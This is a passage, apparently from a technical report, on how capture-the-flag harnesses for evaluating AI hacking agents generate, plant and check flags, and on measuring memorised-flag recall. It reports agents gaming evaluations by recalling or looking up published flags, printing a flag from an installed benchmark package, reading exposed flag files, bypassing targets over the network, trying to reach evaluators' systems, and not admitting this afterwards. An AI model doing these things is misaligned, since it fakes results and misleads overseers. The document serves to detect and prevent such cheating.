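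The harness also has to give each player the file that contains that player's flag. rCTF gives every team the same downloads, so they can't contain a per-team flag. According to its documentation, a challenge with per-team flags needs either a separate running target for each team or a simulated user for the team to attack. Otherwise, the flag stays in the organisers' database and nobody can solve the challenge. PwnHub CTF's *Signed Flag* has a similar restriction. An AI harness can avoid this restriction by generating the download at the start of each run.

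Building a challenge with a new flag requires the source material, which is often lost. Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) collected 700 old challenges in *CTF Archive* and made them playable again. For some, only the compiled program survived, with the original flag inside. A flag stored as plain text could be overwritten with another of the same length, but reverse engineering challenges usually scramble the flag, and a new one would need the same scrambling. Gupta and colleagues left the programs unchanged and wrote a tool called FlagCheck. The player enters the original flag, and if its hash matches the stored one, FlagCheck releases a flag from the training platform that hosts the archive.

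Changing the platform's flag for each run would not stop flag recall, because a model that remembers the original flag can type it into FlagCheck and collect the new one without opening the program. This matters for AI evaluation because Gupta and colleagues report that a US government framework for testing AI models' hacking skills uses their archive. Cryptography, reverse engineering and forensics make up 429 of its 700 challenges. Some of the cryptography challenges may run on a server that can take a new flag, but most of the rest of the 429 would need new files.

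The archive also has 17 challenges in open-source intelligence, which means finding things out from public information. A typical task shows a photograph and asks where it was taken. The answer is a fact about the world, so no harness can change it. Hiding a per-run flag behind the question would only recreate FlagCheck, with the street name as the password, so the evaluator has to change the photograph instead.

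## How the checker knows the right answer

Most checkers compare the submitted string with an answer someone wrote in advance. Inspect Cyber, an open-source package from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a typical example. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes it as a way to build hacking evaluations from two configuration files instead of writing new set-up code each time. One file describes the containers and the network between them. The other, according to UK AISI's *Evaluation Configuration*, has a `flag` field for the correct answer and a list of files to copy into the containers, such as a `flag.txt` for the target.

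Parcel Desk's flag would then be in two places, the staff notes and the `flag` field. If the harness plants a new flag in the notes for each run but nobody updates the field, an agent that carries out the whole SQL injection and submits the new flag scores 0, while an agent that submits the old flag from memory scores 1.

A script could rewrite the flag in both places before each evaluation. But evaluations often repeat a challenge, and every repeat gets the same flag if the script generates it when loading the challenges. The order of the set-up steps can also undo the change. Inspect Cyber copies the listed files into a container after the container's start-up program has run. If that program writes a new flag to `/root/flag.txt` and the list still includes that path, the old flag overwrites the new one.

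### Keeping the value in the harness

Since the harness generates the flag, it can store a copy outside any container the agent can reach. It plants another copy in the target and compares the agent's submission with the stored copy at the end. The outline for Parcel Desk uses this method.

The flag planted in a target has to match the stored copy, but the two can differ in the code from *Write a CTF Agent*, a guide from the security company Dreadnode. The harness takes a flag as a setting and inserts it into each target's Docker image through a build argument. To save time, it skips the build if an image with the right name already exists, unless the user asks for a rebuild. If a researcher changes the flag but forgets to ask for a rebuild, the harness looks for the new flag while the targets still contain the old one, so every agent fails.

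The guide's sample runs skip the build and still succeed, so the flag had presumably not changed since Dreadnode built the images. The code in the guide uses one flag for every challenge in a session, and agents that attempt the same challenge in parallel start from the same image. These are therefore per-build flags, although Dreadnode's *Dangerous Capabilities* says the harness injects unique flags for each instance. The `planted` check in the Parcel Desk outline would catch an outdated image, because it looks for the current flag in the target before the agent starts.

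In a live competition, only the organisers know the flags, so a harness can't check submissions against values it generated itself. *CTFusion* (2026) tests agents in these competitions. The agents share one competition account and submit their flags to a proxy, a program between them and the competition's server. The proxy forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the server, then checks other agents' submissions against it locally, so the scoreboard records only one solve per challenge. This local check assumes that every agent faces the same flag. If each running copy of a target had its own flag, the proxy would compare the second agent's flag with the first agent's and reject a valid solve.

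### Reading the flag from the target

The checker can also look up the answer in the target when the run ends. Inspect Evals does this for 13 challenges that Google DeepMind wrote to test models for dangerous capabilities. According to UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the checker reads the flag from the challenge's containers during scoring, so the dataset doesn't need to include an answer.

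This also keeps the real flags off GitHub, where web crawlers might collect them for training data. The published build files contain only placeholders such as `REPLACE_ME_WITH_RANDOM_FLAG_1`. But the real flags are in the ready-made images that users download, so by default everyone has the same static flags. A lab that wants per-run flags has to build the images itself with new values, but it can keep the checker unchanged.

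*AgentXploit* (2026), which presents an automated system for attacking AI agents' software, uses a similar checker. The attacking agent must write the flag to a proof file. The checker confirms that the file exists, that the flag has the expected format, and that it matches the value in the target's container. Any flag that matches will also have the right format, so the format test is redundant for scoring, but it may help a researcher see what went wrong in a failed run.

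A checker that reads the flag from the target always has the current value, but it is reading from a machine that the agent has just attacked. An agent that can write to the flag's location could replace the flag, submit the replacement, and get a match. This is hard to rule out in challenges where a successful attack gives the agent full control of the machine. A harness can detect this by reading the flag before the agent starts and again at the end. If the two values differ, the flag changed during the run, and a person should read the log before counting the result.

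### When the checker can't read the flag

In the DeepMind challenges, the checker used to raise an error if the target had crashed by the time it tried to read it. Since 5 February 2026, it has instead marked the run as incorrect and attached an explanation. According to the changelog, this lets the evaluation continue. Inspect, the framework the challenges run on, stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains, so one crashed container could stop the other runs too.

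The change makes an infrastructure fault look like a lack of capability. An agent that submits the correct flag gets a 0 if the container dies before scoring, the same as an agent that found nothing. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's general guidance, recommends raising an error for a dead container or a broken environment, which leaves the run out of the score. Its example has four runs: one is correct, one is wrong, one hits a scoring error, and one gets no usable verdict from the AI model that grades it. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two runs have a verdict. Counting the scoring error as a wrong answer would lower the accuracy to 1/3.

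In general, if a model solves a challenge with probability $p$ and faults spoil a fraction $q$ of runs at random, counting faults as failures gives an expected score of

$$p(1-q).$$

A model that solves half its challenges would score 45% if one run in ten broke down. Google DeepMind originally counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. That rule compensates for an occasional fault, but not for a challenge that breaks every time, like XBEN-099 in pwnkit's harness.

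Scores also depend on whether targets that fail to build are counted, and the difference can be large. 0sec (2026) reports in a blog post that the agent pwnkit found 45 flags on the original XBOW challenges, but 39 of the 104 targets didn't build, so it scored 43.3% on all the challenges or 69.2% on those that built. On a repaired copy of the benchmark, the same agent with the same model found 91 of 104 flags, or 87.5%.

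The evaluation could have continued without scoring faults as failures. Inspect can be set to tolerate errors in, say, 10% of runs and leave those runs unscored. But the agent may have caused the fault by crashing the target or deleting the flag. Excluding such runs would inflate the score of an agent that breaks things when it is failing, and repeating them would give it extra attempts. UK AISI gives a similar warning about automatic retries, which can favour the kinds of task that trigger errors most often.

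Dreadnode's *Verification* describes a checker for training tasks that counts an unreadable flag as a failure. The harness also records the reason, `flag_read_failed`, so a researcher can count those runs separately. If the harness also tests the flag at the start of each run, it can void any run in which the flag was never readable. A person then needs to examine only the runs where the flag disappeared later.

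### Keeping only a hash

A checker can store a hash of the flag instead of the flag itself. It applies the same hash function to the agent's submission and compares the two hashes. XBOW does this with the flags that customers plant in their own software, which it calls canary tokens. These are normally random identifiers. At the start of a test, XBOW gives the coordinating program only each token's location and SHA-256 hash.

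The coordinating program can't leak a flag that it doesn't have, and nobody can recover a random identifier from its hash. But a hash doesn't protect a value that is easy to guess. XBOW gives an administrator's email address, `admin-2@example.com`, as an example of a token in an unusual place. An agent could guess that address without finding it, or try likely addresses until one matched the hash.

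Hashes also make mistakes harder to notice. The archive behind the FlagCheck tool, on the training platform pwn.college, stores hashes of old competition flags that people recovered by hand. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports four bugs in this material. A mistyped flag is often easy to spot, but its hash looks like any other. Even a line break at the end of a flag produces a completely different hash, so Dreadnode's checker removes surrounding spaces and line breaks first. CTF-Dojo's automatic tests confirm that each container builds and that its services respond, but they would not detect a wrong hash.

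A hash keeps the flag secret, but the harness has to compute a new one for every run because the flag changes. Some of pwn.college's challenges avoid stored hashes by generating the flag when the container starts and writing it to `/flag`. CTF-Dojo restarts these challenges with a new flag for each attempt.

### Scanning the agent's output

The harness in *Mako* stores the flag it planted. It intercepts the result of every tool the agent uses and searches the raw text for that flag, so it doesn't rely on the agent to submit it. If the flag never appears in those results, the run fails, whatever the agent reports. Dreadnode's guide applies the same test to the output of every command.

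Scanning tool output for the flag prevents an agent from losing credit because it copied the flag incorrectly, but it also gives credit to an agent that printed the flag in a thousand lines of text and never noticed it. A simple scan misses flags that arrive in pieces or encoded. Some SQL injection attacks reveal only one character at a time, and some exploits return encoded data. If the agent assembles the flag itself, no tool output contains the whole flag, so the harness should check the agent's submission as well.

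*Mako* claims that a flag in a tool result "implies genuine exploitation". It argues that the flag is random, so the agent can't have remembered or guessed it, and that XBOW designed each target so that only a complete attack reveals the flag.

Random flags are hard to guess, but guessing was never much of a threat. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of 14 models on Cybench, which uses static flags. Every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none had succeeded.

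The point about the targets' design is weaker because it has to hold for 104 separate pieces of software. If someone leaves a copy of the flag in a readable file, an agent can print it and the scan will record a solve. CAISI found a similar case on Cybench, where agents found a solution in a configuration file that evaluators had accidentally left accessible. A random flag doesn't prevent this, because agents could read a new flag in the same file just as easily.

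The network can provide a shortcut too. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities, and one of its tasks was to make a website contact a forbidden server. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents running GPT-4o consistently passed this task by contacting the server themselves over the Docker network. A per-run flag on that server would have appeared in the agents' output without any attack on the website.

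Mako's developers also changed one target, XBEN-092, by opening a port to an internal service that XBOW's configuration had left closed to outsiders. They argue that the service's own access rules make sense only if outsiders can reach it, which is plausible. But after the change, XBOW's original design no longer guarantees that there is only one way to the flag, so somebody has to check that again.

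None of this shows that any of Mako's 104 solves was false, and the attack logs in the paper look genuine. But a flag in the output proves only that the agent's tools received it during that run. To show that the attack was necessary, the harness could check before each run that the flag doesn't appear in anything an ordinary visitor can read. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, also generates its flags dynamically, but it has an AI judge check that the agent used the intended flaw as well.

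### Correct flags that the checker rejects

A failed attempt at a buffer overflow often crashes the target, and Docker can restart it automatically. If the target's start-up script generates the flag, the restart produces a new one. An agent might find the first flag, crash the target, and then submit the flag it found. A checker that reads the flag from the target at the end would reject that answer, because the target now holds the second flag. A checker that saved the first flag would instead reject an agent that found the second one after the restart. The harness can avoid both errors by generating the flag outside the target and supplying the same value each time the target starts during a run.

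Targets with several replicas have a similar problem. A replica is one of several identical copies of a website that share the incoming requests. If every replica generates its own flag, the agent may read one replica's flag and the checker another's. With $n$ replicas chosen at random, the checker rejects a correct flag with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

or half the time with two replicas. All replicas of one target should therefore get the same flag.

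Per-run flags need a different checking rule when agents work as a team. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran four agents at once on Cybench challenges. Each agent attacked its own copy of the target, and the four shared their findings through a common folder. Cybench's flags are static, so a flag from any copy was correct. If each copy had its own flag, an agent that submitted a teammate's flag would fail unless the checker accepted all four.

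Attempts to stop agents from cheating can also make a challenge impossible. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' harness deletes well-known flag files from the running target, then searches the target for the flag and deletes any other file that contains it. This removes accidental copies, but if the intended attack is to read one of those files, the attack finds nothing. A safer clean-up would leave the intended copy in place. With per-run flags, it would also have to search for the current run's flag.

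The instructions can also describe a different flag from the one the checker accepts. The instructions for one DeepMind challenge in Inspect Evals specified an administrator's "password hash", but the checker accepted only the password itself. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would have failed until UK AISI corrected the wording in May 2026. Settings can also conflict with each other. In the copy of XBEN-099 that pwnkit uses, a settings file contains one flag, but pwnkit's build file replaces it with another. A checker that took its answer from the settings file would reject every solve.

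Running a known solution through the whole harness would reveal most of these faults. UK AISI's *Configuration Validation* describes a tool in Inspect Cyber that runs a solution script without calling a model, then scores the output as if it came from an agent. With per-run flags, the script has to get the flag from the target, because printing a stored flag would test nothing.

### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

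Loose matching lets an agent make many guesses in one answer. The `includes()` checker in Inspect, whose code appears in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, accepts any answer that contains the flag, so an agent could list a thousand possible flags and get credit if one were right. A limit on submissions wouldn't stop this, because the whole list counts as one submission.

By default, `includes()` also ignores the difference between capital and small letters. This doesn't weaken a hexadecimal flag whose letters are all lower-case. But it can ruin a respelled phrase. Take a phrase of 21 letters in which each letter can be small, capital or a digit that resembles it. There are $3^{21}$ spellings, about 10 billion, which is enough for GZCTF's 32-bit minimum. If the checker ignores capitals, two of the three forms of each letter become the same. A model that remembers the phrase and submits it in small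 letters is then right with probability

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{21} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

By default, `includes()` ignores capitals, so if the flag's possible spellings differ only in their capitals, it always accepts the remembered phrase. Researchers can make it case-sensitive. UK AISI's *Scorers* also lists stricter checkers. By default, `match()` accepts the flag only at the end of the answer, but it also ignores capitals. `exact()` standardises the answer and the flag, then requires the whole answer to match.

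An empty flag is worse still, because in most programming languages every string contains the empty string. If the stored flag were empty, the published code of `includes()` would mark any answer as correct. The same applies to Dreadnode's scan of command output. A flag could be empty if a harness failed to read it and passed on an empty value instead of stopping.

A checker may still accept the old static flag after a challenge switches to per-run flags. Inspect lets a challenge have several correct answers, and a developer might add the new flag to the list without removing the old one, perhaps so that old logs still score correctly. An agent could then pass by remembering the old flag, which the switch was meant to prevent.

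Some of Dreadnode's checkers run a script that tests the state of the target instead of comparing flags. One example script performs a SQL injection on a vulnerable website and looks for the cookie that a successful login produces. The site is vulnerable from the start, so the script would succeed even if the agent had done nothing. A script like this should look for a change that only the agent's attack could have made.

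A reference solution can't reveal any of these errors, because it submits the right answer. The harness also needs tests with answers that should fail, such as the old static flag, a flag from another run, the flag's phrase in lowercase, and an empty string.

| Checker design | Example | When it rejects a correct flag | When it accepts a wrong answer or a false solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a stored answer | Inspect Cyber's `flag` field | The target has a new flag | The model remembers the stored flag |
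| Compare with the value the harness generated | Dreadnode's guide, if the agent submitted its flag | The target has an old image or restarts with a new flag | The stored value is empty or the matching is too loose |
| Reuse the first flag that a server accepted | *CTFusion* | Each copy of the target has its own flag | One agent gets the flag from another |
| Read the target at the end | DeepMind challenges in Inspect Evals, *AgentXploit* | The target has crashed or restarted, or another replica has a different flag | The agent has changed the flag |
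| Compare hashes | XBOW's canary tokens, pwn.college's FlagCheck | Somebody hashed a mistyped flag or an extra line break | The agent can guess the flag |
| Scan tool output | *Mako* | The flag arrives encoded or in pieces | The agent finds an exposed flag |

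## How often models submit a flag from memory

One way to test whether a model remembers a flag is to ask for it without providing what the model would need to solve the challenge. *Reveree* did this with 88 reverse engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. The models saw each challenge's description but had no tools or files, not even the program that contained the flag. They had nothing to reverse-engineer, so a complete match almost certainly came from training data.

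Claude Opus 4.7 gave two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%) and seven in part (25.9%). GPT-5 also gave seven in part, and OpenAI's programming model Codex gave five (18.5%), but neither gave a complete flag. On NYU CTF Bench, no model gave a complete flag, and none had partial matches on more than two of the 61 challenges (3.3%). The samples are small, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 23% for two out of 27, and up to about 5% for zero out of 61.

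A partial match only requires four consecutive characters in common with the real flag. How strongly it suggests that the model remembers the flag depends on where those characters are. Many picoCTF flags consist of a phrase about the challenge followed by random characters. If a challenge is about passwords, a model could guess `pass`. A match in the random characters is much harder to explain by guessing. If the real flag and the model's answer both end in eight random hexadecimal characters, there are 25 ways to line up four consecutive characters of one ending with four of the other. Each has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so the chance of a lucky match is about 1 in 2,600.

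*Reveree* counts both kinds of match together, so some of the seven may be guesses. Others may be complete flags from the wrong instance. Write-ups of the same picoCTF problem can give flags that end in different characters, as they do for InterCode's disk-image challenge, so a model that recited a write-up's flag exactly could still match only part of the benchmark's copy.

The test could also underestimate recall. In a real run, the model sees file names, error messages and text inside the program, any of which might help it remember a flag that it couldn't produce from the description alone.

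### What recall adds to a score

Let $s$ be the share of challenges that an agent can solve honestly and $r$ the share whose flags its model can recall. Recall raises the score only on challenges that the agent would otherwise fail, which are a fraction $1-s$ of the total. If the two abilities are independent, the expected score with static flags is

$$s + r(1-s).$$

With $s = 0.60$ and $r = 0.074$ (Opus 4.7's rate of exact recall on picoCTF), the score is about 0.63. With per-run flags it would be 0.60, so the static flags add about three percentage points.

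Recall inflates scores more for weak agents and difficult benchmarks. An agent that actually solves 5% of the challenges and recalls 7.4% of the flags would score 12%, more than double its real solve rate. By contrast, Opus 4.7 solved 25 of *Reveree*'s 27 picoCTF challenges when it had the files, and using the formula to correct for recall lowers its score only from 92.6% to 92.0%. Models remember picoCTF's flags best, but strong models already solve nearly all of these challenges, so recall can add little to their scores.

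The ability to solve a challenge and the ability to recall its flag probably aren't independent. Popular beginner challenges have the most write-ups, and a good agent would solve most of those challenges without recall. The score of an agent with $s = 0.60$ would stay at 60% if it could honestly solve every challenge whose flag it remembers, and would rise to $s + r$, or 67.4%, if it could solve none of them.

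The formula also assumes that an agent submits every flag it can recall. Checking whether agents do this requires reading the logs.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues traced flags through their logs with a method they call CTF-Abacus. Their 1,435 attempts came from six models and 240 challenges, drawn from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, Cybench and a smaller benchmark called CTFTiny. For each run, the method:

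1. puts the agent's commands and their outputs in order;
2. uses an AI judge to label each step with a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a flaw, and to find the first step that really attacked the target;
3. finds where the flag first appeared, which could be in output from the target, on an outside website, or in the model's own reasoning;
4. checks whether the attack came before the flag.

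Human reviewers then examined all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, to decide whether the model had worked them out or remembered them. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in total. Milner and colleagues' percentages and case counts give the following breakdown:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share | What a per-run flag would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% | Nothing |
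| Worked it out by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% | Nothing, if the reasoning was real |
| Found it exposed | 151 | 14.3% | Nothing |
| Recalled it | 9 | 0.9% | The checker rejects it |
| Looked it up outside the target | 8 | 0.8% | The checker rejects it |
| Leak, guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% | Depends on the case |

The last four rows make up the 171 flags (16.2% of the total) that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Only 17 of these involved recall or lookup, while 151 were exposed.

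The two runs described earlier, in which agents got full marks without reaching their targets, are examples of recall and lookup. In the InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro searched its own machine after the downloads failed, found only empty files, and then produced the flag in its reasoning. With a per-run flag, that string would not have matched.

In the Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 learned how to find the flag as well as the flag itself. According to the organisers' write-up, the website exposed its `.git` directory, where Git stores a project's history, and the flag was in an earlier version of the site. The agent could have used this method on a working copy of the site to get a new flag. But it couldn't reach the site, so it could only submit the published flag, which would have been wrong if the evaluation had used per-run flags.

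In both runs, a new flag would have changed the score from 1 to 0. A 0 would be an improvement, but it still wouldn't measure skill, because neither agent had a target to attack, so the harness should have voided both runs. Agents may be especially likely to look for shortcuts when a target is broken. The most striking case in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) also involved a misconfigured challenge that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

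A per-run flag would not prevent the 151 exposed flags, because the agents read them during the run. In Cybench's `robust_cbc`, all six models got the flag without carrying out the intended attack, possibly because of how the harness packaged the challenge. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models, including five of Milner and colleagues' six, on the same challenge in a different harness. Only three passed when the instructions did not forbid cheating, which suggests the flag was harder to find there.

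The figure of 151 is less certain than the count of recalled flags. A command such as `strings`, which prints the readable text in a program, may expose a flag by accident in one challenge and be the intended solution in another. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell the difference in very easy challenges. When security researchers rejudged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, they agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag was exposed. If that rate holds for all 151, about 20 are doubtful, but exposed flags would still outnumber recalled and looked-up ones by more than seven to one.

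The 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning are harder to check from a log, because a model that already knows an answer can write a plausible derivation that ends with it. In one challenge, `rev-76`, the reviewers credited all six models with deriving the flag without running an attack. Repeating the challenge with a new flag would show whether such derivations are real, since a false one would still end with the old flag.

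The share of unsupported solves also differs between benchmarks. On CTFTiny, 8.6% of the recovered flags were unsupported, compared with 31.0% on Cybench, where agents recovered the fewest flags. A difficult benchmark can therefore still have many false solves, and changing the flags would not have prevented most of those in this audit.

### Looking the flag up during a run

Agents rarely looked up answers in Milner and colleagues' logs, but they do so much more often when they have a search tool. *CTFusion* added web search to an agent called D-CIPHER and tested it on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges. D-CIPHER's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, averaged over three models with up to three attempts per challenge. In D-CIPHER's logs, the agent tried to cheat 71 times, copying a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and using a published write-up in eight.

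The experiment shows what agents can do with search, but not how often they would search on their own, because the modified instructions required every plan to begin with a web search. The example plan also suggested researching "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Some of the improvement may have come from ordinary technical research, which human players also do.

In one run, on a challenge called 1nsayne, the agent read the benchmark's documentation, installed the benchmark's Python package and printed the flag from it. A sandbox that blocks ordinary websites but allows software downloads might not prevent this. With a per-run flag, the printed flag would be wrong, because the package contains only the published value.

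Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents search tools but didn't tell them to search first. Each of the 22 models attempted 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating.

Hamin and Edelman had earlier reported that agents solved Cybench tasks using flags or walkthroughs found online in only 0.3% of CAISI's logs. There were three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the other models. CAISI's percentage is a share of all logs, including failures, while Kouremetis and colleagues' is a share of passes. CAISI counted only solves that depended on a solution found online, but Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a challenge by name as cheating, even if it returned nothing. CAISI's agents also had to search the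 web with ordinary programming tools, and its models were older.

The 78 passes include some where the model searched but found nothing useful, so a per-run flag would have prevented fewer than 78. Two of the logs show which kind of pass it would have prevented. In a reverse engineering challenge called `sop`, Claude Opus 4.8 studied the program, then downloaded the organisers' write-ups and found the flag in a solution script. It compared hashes to confirm that its program was the published one, and submitted the flag. If the harness had built the program with a new flag, the hashes would have differed and the published flag would have been wrong.

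The other agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, spent more than 200 messages trying to reach a blocked page in a web challenge called `locktalk`. A write-up showed that an extra slash in the address would get past the block. The agent used this trick on the target and got the flag there, so a new flag would not have stopped it.

Telling agents not to cheat reduced improper web searches more than it reduced searches for exposed flags. Under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, the number of runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25. The number in which agents looked for flags or answer files on their own machine rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Like per-run flags, instructions don't reliably stop agents from finding exposed flags, so a harness that uses both still has to keep its answer files where agents can't reach them.

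### Reused challenges and live ones

*CTFusion* also compared old challenges with ones that no model could have seen. It entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, which had a total of 176 challenges, and ran the same agents on the 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Across three models and two agents, the average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the live ones.

Memory may explain the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime gives each competition a weight, based partly on participation and community votes, which players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. But a weight describes a whole competition, and the agents could have found individual challenges easier or harder than human players did. *CTFusion* therefore treats the comparison as suggestive and doesn't estimate how much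 of the gap is due to difficulty and how much to memory.

The inflation formula shows how much recall would be needed to explain the whole gap. If the agents' honest success rate on the old challenges were also 6.3%, they would need to recall

$$r = \frac{0.144 - 0.063}{1 - 0.063} \approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6% of the flags. *Reveree* found no complete recall in 61 NYU challenges, which makes a rate above about 5% unlikely. That result covers only reverse engineering and mostly newer models, so it isn't decisive. Still, remembered flag strings probably explain only part of the gap at most. The rest would have to come from difficulty or from other kinds of memory, such as the cues that *Reveree* tested by renaming and paraphrasing challenges.

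In a second experiment, *CTFusion* tried to suppress memory by instructing D-CIPHER, without web search, not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Across two models, the number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. *CTFusion* attributes much of this drop to contamination, but the instruction could also have discouraged agents from using the general security knowledge they need for an honest solve. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Replacing the flags would be a cleaner test because the agent's instructions could stay the same.

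### Using an old flag to detect recall

Once a harness switches to per-run flags, it can check submissions for the old ones, much as picoCTF's organisers checked for flags from other instances. If no copy of an old flag was left in this run's target, an agent that submits that flag must have got it from somewhere else.

Counting the runs in which an agent submits only the old flag also measures how much recall would inflate the score, without assuming that recall and skill are independent. Suppose agents submit the current flag in 60 of 100 runs and only the old flag in three others. The score is 60%, but it would have been 63% with a static flag.

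For this to work, an old flag mustn't end the run. Cybench normally accepts a single answer, so an agent that remembers a flag could submit it immediately and lose the chance to solve the challenge. If agents always did this, the expected score with per-run flags would fall to

$$s(1-r),$$

or 55.6% in the earlier example, which is below the agent's honest ability of 60%. The harness should record the old flag, mark it as wrong, and let the agent continue. It should also search the model's reasoning, where available, because an agent may recall a flag and decide not to submit it.

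An agent that submits an old flag may have recalled it or looked it up. If the agent had internet access, a person can check the log for the website or download that supplied the flag. When several old values exist, the one submitted is also a clue to where the agent got it. In InterCode's disk-image challenge, an answer ending in `f5565e7b` points to the benchmark or something copied from it, while one ending in `69ab1dc8` points to the published write-up.

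A complete match is unlikely to be a lucky guess, since none of the guesses in CAISI's Cybench logs succeeded and Milner and colleagues found only one guessed flag among 1,056. For partial matches, a harness could look for fragments of an old flag's random ending rather than fragments of its phrase, which would also catch agents that had only guessed the theme.

The detector looks for a string match, so it works whether or not the model admits where the string came from. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. They also often took the prohibited action without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

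Per-run flags also have advantages over searching logs for suspicious behaviour. *Reveree* describes an earlier test by the developers of EnIGMA, another agent for CTF challenges, which flagged runs that submitted a flag in a single step or without any analysis. That test catches an agent that recites the answer at once, like the second agent in Parcel Desk. It can miss an agent that tries some commands before falling back on memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed downloads might have been enough to avoid detection. Quick solves can also be legitimate, since many picoCTF challenges in *Reveree*'s experiments needed little analysis and successful runs took a median of 0.6 minutes.

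Milner and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, classifying runs by keywords in the command that first produced the flag. The method marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost no better than chance. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and find the flag by accident in another, but legitimate analysis can't explain an old flag submitted in a run that contains only a new one.

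*EnIGMA* also estimated contamination by testing agents on challenges newer than the models' training data. As in *CTFusion*'s live competitions, the new challenges may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Replacing a challenge's flag and checking whether a model submits the old one avoids this problem, because only the answer changes.

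## Remembered methods survive a new flag

Suppose a model has trained on a write-up of Parcel Desk, and the harness now plants a new flag for every run. The old flag no longer works, but the write-up also explains that the tracking form is open to SQL injection and that the secret is in a table called `notes`. The agent sends one request for the contents of `notes`, without having to look for the flaw or list the tables, and the page prints the new flag. The agent scores 1, the same as an agent that found everything for itself.

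The same thing happens when the flag is part of the puzzle. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, a benchmark of cryptography tasks, give the example of a challenge from a 2023 competition. Its program turns the flag into a number $m$ and encrypts it with RSA, a widely used cipher that raises the message to a public power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large public number $n$. The program makes the mistake of encrypting the same message twice, with the same $n$ but different powers:

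$$c_1 = m^{71} \bmod n, \qquad c_2 = m^{101} \bmod n.$$

Since $37 \times 71 - 26 \times 101 = 1$, anyone can combine the two results to recover the message:

$$c_1^{37} \cdot c_2^{-26} \equiv m^{2627-2626} = m \pmod n.$$

The numbers 37 and −26 depend only on 71 and 101. If the harness runs the program again with a new flag, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $n$ all change, but an old solution script still prints the correct flag. Even the old flag is a hint to the method, because it is a respelling of "Euclid the goat", and Euclid's algorithm is the standard way to find 37 and −26.

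### What a write-up is worth without its flag

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* comes closest to testing this directly. Its researchers collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime and matched 252 of them to 150 of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges. They removed anything that might be a flag, and two of them read the matched write-ups to check that none remained. Six models then attempted the challenges with and without hints. In the runs with hints, the prompt included a write-up if the challenge had one and told the model to use it as inspiration. Removing the flag from a write-up has much the same effect as changing the flag in the target, because the old answer is gone but the rest of the solution still works.

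On average, the models solved 168 challenges without hints and 217 with them. The solve rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 12.9% to 21.1% for Qwen3-14B, the weakest model. The paper gives the average gain as 7.4%, meaning percentage points. The models solved 29% more challenges with hints than without them.

The gain was probably much larger on the 150 challenges that had write-ups, since the other 508 were the same in both conditions. If all 49 extra solves came from those 150, their solve rate rose by about 33 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 67 extra solves, or 45 points. These are estimates, because chance differences between runs would also have changed some results among the other 508. The write-ups could contain paths, offsets or whole exploit scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the general method helped by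 itself.

A model can copy a command exactly from a write-up in its prompt, but it may retain only the gist of a write-up it saw in training, or nothing at all. The write-ups were public before the experiment, so the runs without hints already included whatever the models remembered. If the models had memorized the write-ups, reading them again would have added little. The experiment therefore shows that a solution is valuable without its flag, and that these models were far from remembering every solution.

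Other benchmarks show how much outside knowledge can help when the answer changes. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the cores of those operating systems. The harness generates new values for its checks, such as random numbers planted in memory each time the machine starts. Eleven combinations of agent and model attempted 45 tasks with and without a program that triggers the flaw, and succeeded in 113 of 495 attempts with the program and 37 of 495 without it. The program didn't contain the whole solution, and even the best combination failed 14 of the 45 tasks with it.

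Much of a write-up's value may come from telling the reader where to look. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* describes a test on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Agents' success rate at exploiting a flaw rose from 63% to 96% when they received hints about its location.

### Renaming a challenge

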